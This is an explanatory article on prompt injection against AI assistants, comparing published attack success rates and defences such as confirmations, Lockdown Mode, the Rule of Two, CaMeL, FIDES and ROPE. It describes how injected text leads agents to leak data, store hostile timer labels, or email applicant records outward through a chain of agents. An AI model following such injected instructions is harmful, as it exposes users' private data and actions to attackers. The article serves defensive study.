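OpenAI and Anthropic publish prompt injection results in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German IT company ctsd, gives the rates of successful indirect attacks on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports the results OpenAI published for GPT-6 Sol on October 7. The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from the agency Digital Applied (2026).

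| Model | Reported | Type of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Adaptive attacks on programming tasks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Direct, from GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | Indirect | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Direct | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Indirect | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Direct | 0.01% |
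| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Indirect | 2.87% |

These results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November 2026, and none covers Google's Gemini 4. Google's 2025 and 2026 posts on hardening Gemini describe its tests but don't give attack success rates.

The clearest pattern in the table is the difference between direct and indirect attacks. OpenAI's two GPT-6 models followed only about one in 10,000 direct injections, but GPT-6 Sol followed roughly one in 35 indirect ones and GPT-6 Astra one in 12. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 also failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content than through the chat itself. The indirect figures therefore matter more for people who let an assistant read their email. At GPT-6 Sol's rate, 24 independent attempts would give an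 attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the models, because the companies generally write their own scenarios and choose their own attackers. Opus 5's lower rate than GPT-6 Astra's may reflect an easier test. Even results from one company can be hard to compare. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 97% on several tests of indirect injection, which implies that fewer than 3% of attacks succeeded. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 8.5%. A harder test seems a likelier explanation than weaker defences, because OpenAI had said that its latest models had become too good for the commonly used tests. The improvement from 8.5% to 2.87% a month later may also be partly due to a change in the test.

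Digital Applied reports that Anthropic allowed 200 attempts in each scenario when it tested Fable 5. If 0.41% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, each scenario had 0.82 successes on average. Every attempt could have worked in a few scenarios and none in the rest, or exactly one attempt could have worked in 82% of the scenarios. The difference matters to users because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

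Results also depend on whether the company tested the model alone or with the classifiers and other checks in the finished product, as with the two figures for Opus 4.6. An outside test that tests every model the same way avoids some of these problems. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Across Anthropic's own tests of malicious attacks on agents, however, Mythos 5 performed about as well as two of the company's earlier models.

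## Defences that limit what a misled assistant can do

Some injections still succeed against the best recent models, so careful designers assume that an outsider will sometimes control a model's requests. They limit the damage with ordinary software, which can keep private data out of the context window, block certain tool calls or ask the user to approve them first. These limits work even when the model does not detect an attack, but each covers only certain actions, and most make the assistant less useful or more annoying to use.

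### Apple's tea-party app

Apple teaches this approach with Loose Leaf, its imaginary social network for tea drinkers. A new feature in the app organises a tea party by looking for a good time in the user's calendar, choosing guests and teas from friends' profiles, and ordering the tea.

The developer begins by listing what enters the context window: the system prompt, the user's request, past orders, saved recipes, upcoming calendar events and the friends' feed. Apple marks the calendar and the feed as untrusted, since a "friend" can post anything to the feed. The saved recipes may need the same label because Loose Leaf users can send each other recipes.

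Next, the developer considers what an attacker could do with each action.

| Action | Possible harm | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Order tea | The user loses money | Confirmation before every order |
| Post to the public feed and fetch new posts | Private data becomes public | Redaction, and a check before posting |
| Set a brewing timer | Little at once, but the label can store hostile text | Confirmation in some situations |
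| Delete a photo | The user loses data, especially if there is no undo | Confirmation and an unlocked device |

**Redaction.** Past orders can contain names and addresses, which the model doesn't need to choose a tea. The developer's code can replace them with placeholders before the model reads the orders, and an injection cannot leak an address that the model never received. The ordering software can still add the delivery address afterwards. Redaction protects only the details that the code finds, and Apple's sample leaves that code for the developer to write. The code also has to repeat the replacement on every pass of the model unless the developer stores the result.

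In Apple's sample code, a check written by the developer runs before every tool call. It asks the user to confirm any tea order and lets every other call through. A malicious post in the feed could not make this agent buy 50 boxes of tea without the user's agreement, but it might make the agent publish the user's calendar, because the sample lacks the rule about posting that a real app would need.

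A confirmation prompt has to show the right details. Suppose a user asks for one box of tea and an injection changes the order to 50. The user is expecting a confirmation prompt, so they may well approve it unless it states the quantity and price. The app should take those figures from the tool call itself, because a misled model could describe the order falsely.

**Device unlocking.** People can use Siri from the lock screen, so someone who picks up a locked phone could try to delete photos or read private data. Apple lets developers require the user to unlock the device before an action runs. Apple sets a minimum requirement for its standard types of action, and developers who try to weaken it get an error when building the app. Developers have to set the requirement themselves for actions they design. NowSecure warns that a configuration mistake could expose sensitive functions. Requiring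 an unlock mainly protects against a person holding the phone, and does little against a malicious email that Siri reads while the owner is using the device.

### How Siri decides when to ask

Loose Leaf can also offer its actions to Siri AI, in which case Apple's software decides when to ask for confirmation. To offer an action, the developer matches it to a schema, Apple's standard definition of a common action such as deleting photos. Each schema includes fixed risk data based on the action's side effects. Apple considers an action riskier if it deletes something, sends data out or changes shared content.

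1. Siri's model chooses an action and fills in its details.
2. Before the action runs, separate software combines the fixed risk data with the current state of the system.
3. If the combined risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm.
4. If the user declines, the action never runs.

The brewing timer shows why the fixed data is not enough. Even a seemingly harmless action like creating a timer can be used in an attack, because the schema allows a text label that the model writes. An injection in an email could make Siri store the attacker's text as a label. When the user later asks which timers are running, Siri reads the labels, and the hostile text enters a context window that doesn't contain the email.

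Apple uses the state of the system to decide whether Siri should ask for confirmation in cases such as setting a timer. Asking every time would irritate users, while never asking could let an outsider choose the timer's label. Apple does not specify which facts about the system count, but an obvious one is whether Siri has just read untrusted content. If the user asks aloud for a four-minute timer and nothing else is in the context window, no outsider could have chosen the label.

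The operating system is well placed to make this decision because Siri can combine actions from several apps to answer one request. As NowSecure explains, an app controls which actions it offers but not when Siri selects them. The timer app cannot detect that Siri read a stranger's email a moment earlier. Apple's session gives no figures for how often Siri asks or how many harmful actions the questions prevent.

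### Google's limits on links, images and websites

Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, which blocks the method EchoLeak used to take data out of Copilot. Google also checks links with Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites, and replaces bad ones in Gemini's answers with the words "suspicious link removed". The image rule is stronger because it applies to every outside image, while the link rule applies only to addresses Google already suspects and might miss a new one. Neither rule covers data that leaves by other means, such as the calendar event in Miggo Security's attack.

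Gemini also asks the user to confirm some risky actions. In Google's example, a user tells Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events. Gemini lists the three events it found, so the user can see exactly what it would delete, and waits for approval.

Google has added further limits to Chrome's agent, which can shop and make bookings on websites. TechBriefly's *Google uses Gemini critic model to monitor Chrome agents* (2025) describes "Agent Origin Sets", which confine the agent to two groups of sites. It can read sites in both groups but act on only one of them. Hidden text on a review site can't send the agent to the user's bank, provided the bank is in neither group. This doesn't help when the hostile text is on the same site as the valuable action, such as a shop where strangers write the product descriptions and the user has saved a payment card. In those cases Chrome relies on the user.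 AiNews' *Google Explains How Chrome Secures Agentic AI Features* reports that Chrome requires explicit approval for purchases and for access to banking and medical sites.

In Chrome, a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only a description of the action and not the page itself, so text on the page can't reach it directly. However, the critic is a probabilistic defence, and Google describes Chrome's protections as a mixture of deterministic and probabilistic defences. The critic also can't detect whether the agent chose a product because of a fake review, since it doesn't receive the reviews.

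### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that blocks many of the ways data can leave a conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on June 4. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the setting and noted that even free accounts could be eligible.

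With the mode on, ChatGPT reads web pages only from stored copies. In the CoSnitch and Grok attacks, the assistant leaked data by requesting a web address that contained it. A request for a stored copy stays inside OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server never receives it. The mode also turns off file downloads, agent mode (in which ChatGPT operates websites) and deep research (in which it compiles long reports from many sources). On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and stops connected apps from making changes when either would conflict with its protections. Users also lose access to current web pages and ChatGPT's shopping and finance features.

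Lockdown Mode leaves some routes open. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting does not affect network access in Codex. It also does not automatically disable every connected app in workspaces that an organisation manages, so administrators have to choose which apps are safe. OpenAI advises them to avoid any action that changes something an attacker might be able to see.

Lockdown Mode also does not change how ChatGPT's memory works. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat from a menu. If an attacker could alter the memory, as Varonis did with Copilot's, text from a protected chat might cause harm in another chat where the user had turned the mode off.

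In February, OpenAI said the mode was intended for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and that most people did not need it. Executives are likelier targets, but anyone can receive a malicious email. OpenAI also acknowledged that the industry has not fully addressed the risks of some network features. It now marks these features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex with an "Elevated Risk" label, which warns users but does not block anything.

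### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted content.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable way to check them.

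Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which would normally have all three properties. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. Malicious messages could still arrive, because criminals take over people's accounts and friends forward messages that strangers wrote. The developer could instead remove the private data by running the assistant in a test environment, but then it couldn't help users with their real mail. The most practical choice is to let it read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft.

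An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could search the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. It must not regain that ability later in the session, because a hostile web page might still be in its context window.

The rule addresses only the worst outcomes. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that reads arbitrary websites and fills in forms but has no access to private data. A malicious page could still make it submit false information. The rule is guidance for people who build agents, so users can't switch it on and may be unable to tell whether a product follows it.

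### Separating planning from reading: CaMeL

Another approach is to keep untrusted content away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison proposed a design of this kind in April 2023. It uses two models, a privileged one that can call tools but never reads outside text, and a quarantined one that reads outside text but has no tools. Google DeepMind built on the idea in 2025 with a research system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it would handle a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting, when the document's name and Bob's address are both in the meeting notes:

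1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the notes and records where they came from and who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a document name and an email address.
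4. The interpreter stores both values without showing them to the privileged model, and records that they came from the notes.
5. The interpreter fetches the document and records who may read it.
6. Before the document goes out, a policy written in ordinary code checks these records. If the address is one the user already trusts, the interpreter sends the document. If not, it can ask the user.

Suppose the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the user's files. The program has no step that deletes anything, and the quarantined model can't add one. Untrusted text can't add actions to the plan, a property called control-flow integrity.

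A false address is harder to stop because the plan still looks correct if the quarantined model returns the attacker's address as Bob's. Willison's original design had this flaw. CaMeL's policy catches the substitution because the interpreter records that the address came from the notes, and the address isn't on the trusted list. But the attacker could also replace the document's name, and CaMeL will send Bob the wrong document if the policy allows him to read it.

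Willison also points out a privacy benefit. The privileged model needs to be highly capable, but it never receives the user's emails or files. A smaller model on the user's device could read them, so a cloud provider might receive only the request.

CaMeL checks its policies against one tool call at a time. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out that this makes it hard to express a rule about a whole task, such as a requirement to close or escalate every security incident before finishing. It also allows a plan to run for a long time before a policy stops its last step. Their extension checks the program before any tool runs. If a path through the program breaks a rule, the extension describes that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan.

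### How many tasks CaMeL can complete

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging apps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's original completion rate as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) later tested an adaptation of CaMeL's published code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the paper's own defence, completed 59. The choice of model and the adaptation may explain part of the gap between the two CaMeL results, so neither is a definitive measure of how much the design reduces task completion.

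CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less when the underlying model is better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave five models 112 professional tasks that several agents had to share. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures reflect only the difficulty of planning in advance. Policies would presumably block some more tasks.

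Planning is difficult because the model has to write the whole program before it has any results. An ordinary agent can open a file and choose its next step based on the format. CaMeL's planner needs the format beforehand, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool's description.

The problem is worse for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, where a window may open in an unexpected place or a button may not respond. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the plans for such an agent averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, the points where the program chooses between alternatives. Plans for AgentDojo tasks had about 5 tool calls and 4 branches.

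CaMeL's protection also depends heavily on its policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

In two of the trials without policies, even the separation between planning and reading failed. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested, so whoever wrote the file controlled the agent. The same problem arises when a user tells an assistant to "do what this note says". Protecting the user's plan does not prevent this, because the plan is to follow the outside text.

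### Labels instead of a fixed plan: FIDES and ROPE

Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent plan one step at a time. It attaches an integrity label to each piece of data, recording whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, recording who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. For example, if Anna and Ben may read one email, and Ben and Cara another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

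FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model by storing it under a name, much as CaMeL does. The planning model can pass the stored text to a tool without reading it, or query a quarantined model about it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. The planning model can safely receive that answer because it is too short to contain an injected instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the time and participants, which go directly to the calendar tool.

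Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, but none succeeded against FIDES with policies once the researchers discounted three cases they considered misjudged. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Type of task | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
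|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Policies made the basic agent almost useless for messaging, because reading one untrusted message blocked most of its further actions. FIDES recovered some of that loss by storing the untrusted text away from the planning model. FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel, where the policies allowed many tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted content. GPT-4o often had trouble using the stored text correctly. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, raised FIDES' travel score from 41% to 68%.

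Some of the remaining failures were by design. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES refused to make payments based on a file that an attacker could have changed. This is the safe choice, but it also stops users from paying genuine bills this way.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to allow more of these legitimate tasks by checking who supplied each sensitive detail. Before the agent reads any outside content, a model uses the user's request to decide which sources may supply details such as the recipient of a payment. Ordinary software then checks the details of each sensitive tool call against those sources. If the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in Alice's email, ROPE can accept an account number from a message that the email system has verified as Alice's, but it rejects one from a message that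 merely claims to be from her.

In a test with GPT-4o mini, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%. ROPE applies the authority test that Zhang and colleagues proposed, at least where a system can verify the source. It can't protect the user if Alice is dishonest or her account has been hacked.

### Which defences consumers can use

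Most of the strongest designs are still tools for developers. The table shows who could use each defence in early December 2026.

| Defence | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Siri's risk-based confirmations | Consumers with Siri AI, which is still in beta |
| Redaction and checks in Apple's framework | Developers, whose users benefit if the app includes them |
| Gemini's link and image rules | Consumers and businesses |
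| Chrome's limits on websites | People who use Chrome's agent |
| Lockdown Mode | Eligible personal accounts and business plans, as an option |
| Rule of Two | Developers, as guidance |
| FIDES | Developers |
| CaMeL | Researchers and developers |

On May 20, 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Google Cloud describes Chrome's critic as partly inspired by CaMeL, but the critic judges individual actions and does not give Chrome CaMeL's guarantee.

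### Approving requests by habit

Several of these defences end by asking the user for approval, which works only if the user reads the request. People who see many similar requests tend to approve them automatically, a problem known as confirmation fatigue.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant asks for approval ten times a day and one request in 5,000 results from an attack. The first malicious request would appear after about 500 days on average. By then, the user could have formed a habit of pressing "yes" after correctly approving thousands of legitimate requests.

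Meta says the Rule of Two can fail through a user "blindly confirming" a warning, and the CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among the system's limitations. Willison adds that experts are vulnerable too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message in 2025 while tired from jet lag.

There is little direct evidence on how often people approve a harmful action that an AI assistant proposes. Tallam and Miller write that over 30% of users click on seemingly harmless links prepared by an attacker. But the paper they cite compares machine-learning methods for detecting phishing, so it only weakly supports a claim about human behaviour. Clicking a link in an email also differs from approving an action suggested by one's own assistant, which people may trust more.

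The usual remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Siri's risk evaluation is meant to limit questions to high-risk actions. Tallam and Miller suggest three levels: reading open data needs no approval, changing the user's own files needs a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved, and sending email or money needs stronger proof of identity. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* argues that labels can reduce the need for human approval, because software can allow actions it can show to be safe.

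Users should give each question more attention if the assistant asks fewer of them, but someone has to decide which actions to allow without asking. If that decision is wrong, as it could be with the timer, the user has no chance to object. Proof of identity, such as a fingerprint, doesn't solve the problem either, because it shows that the right person approved a payment but not that they noticed the wrong account number.

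### When text loses its label

A defence based on where text came from fails if the system loses the record of its source. In the simple case of the brewing timer, a stranger's words return to the assistant as the user's own timer label. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same weakness between agents that each used CaMeL.

In one demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had planted an injection. The coordinating agent correctly treated the records as untrusted, but then included the summary in its request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the entire request as its user's instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

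Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each task, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the remedy. The attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the test provides little evidence about adaptive attacks on the newest models. The demonstration of the weakness is stronger evidence because it shows how the guarantee fails. Assistants that pass work to other agents will also need to pass on the labels.

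### Harm without a tool call

Defences that only check tool calls cannot catch harm in the assistant's answer. Lockdown Mode can prevent a hidden instruction in an uploaded file from sending data to an attacker, but OpenAI warns that the instruction could still make ChatGPT give an incorrect answer. Meta does not intend the Rule of Two to prevent misinformation, and Ma and colleagues exclude misleading replies from ROPE's protection.

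The same is true of designs that separate planning from reading. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. FIDES guarantees that text in the emails can't change the recipient or add another action. But an email could contain an instruction to the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and FIDES would deliver it. A stricter policy could forbid the agent to send anything that came from untrusted text, but then the agent couldn't send any summary of the emails.

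This kind of harm can be serious, as in the bunq demonstration and the phishing emails that Barracuda described. Tallam and Miller describe a document with a line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If the assistant repeats that line in its summary, an employee might follow it. The employee would then send the file from their own email program, and the assistant's software would have no tool call to block.

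Tallam and Miller propose scanning each answer for suspicious instructions and links before the user sees it. The scanner would be another classifier, so it would catch some attacks, miss others and raise some false alarms. It would have particular trouble with a summary that leaves something out, because it can't scan text that isn't there. An assistant could link each statement to the email it came from, so that the user can check anything important before acting on it.
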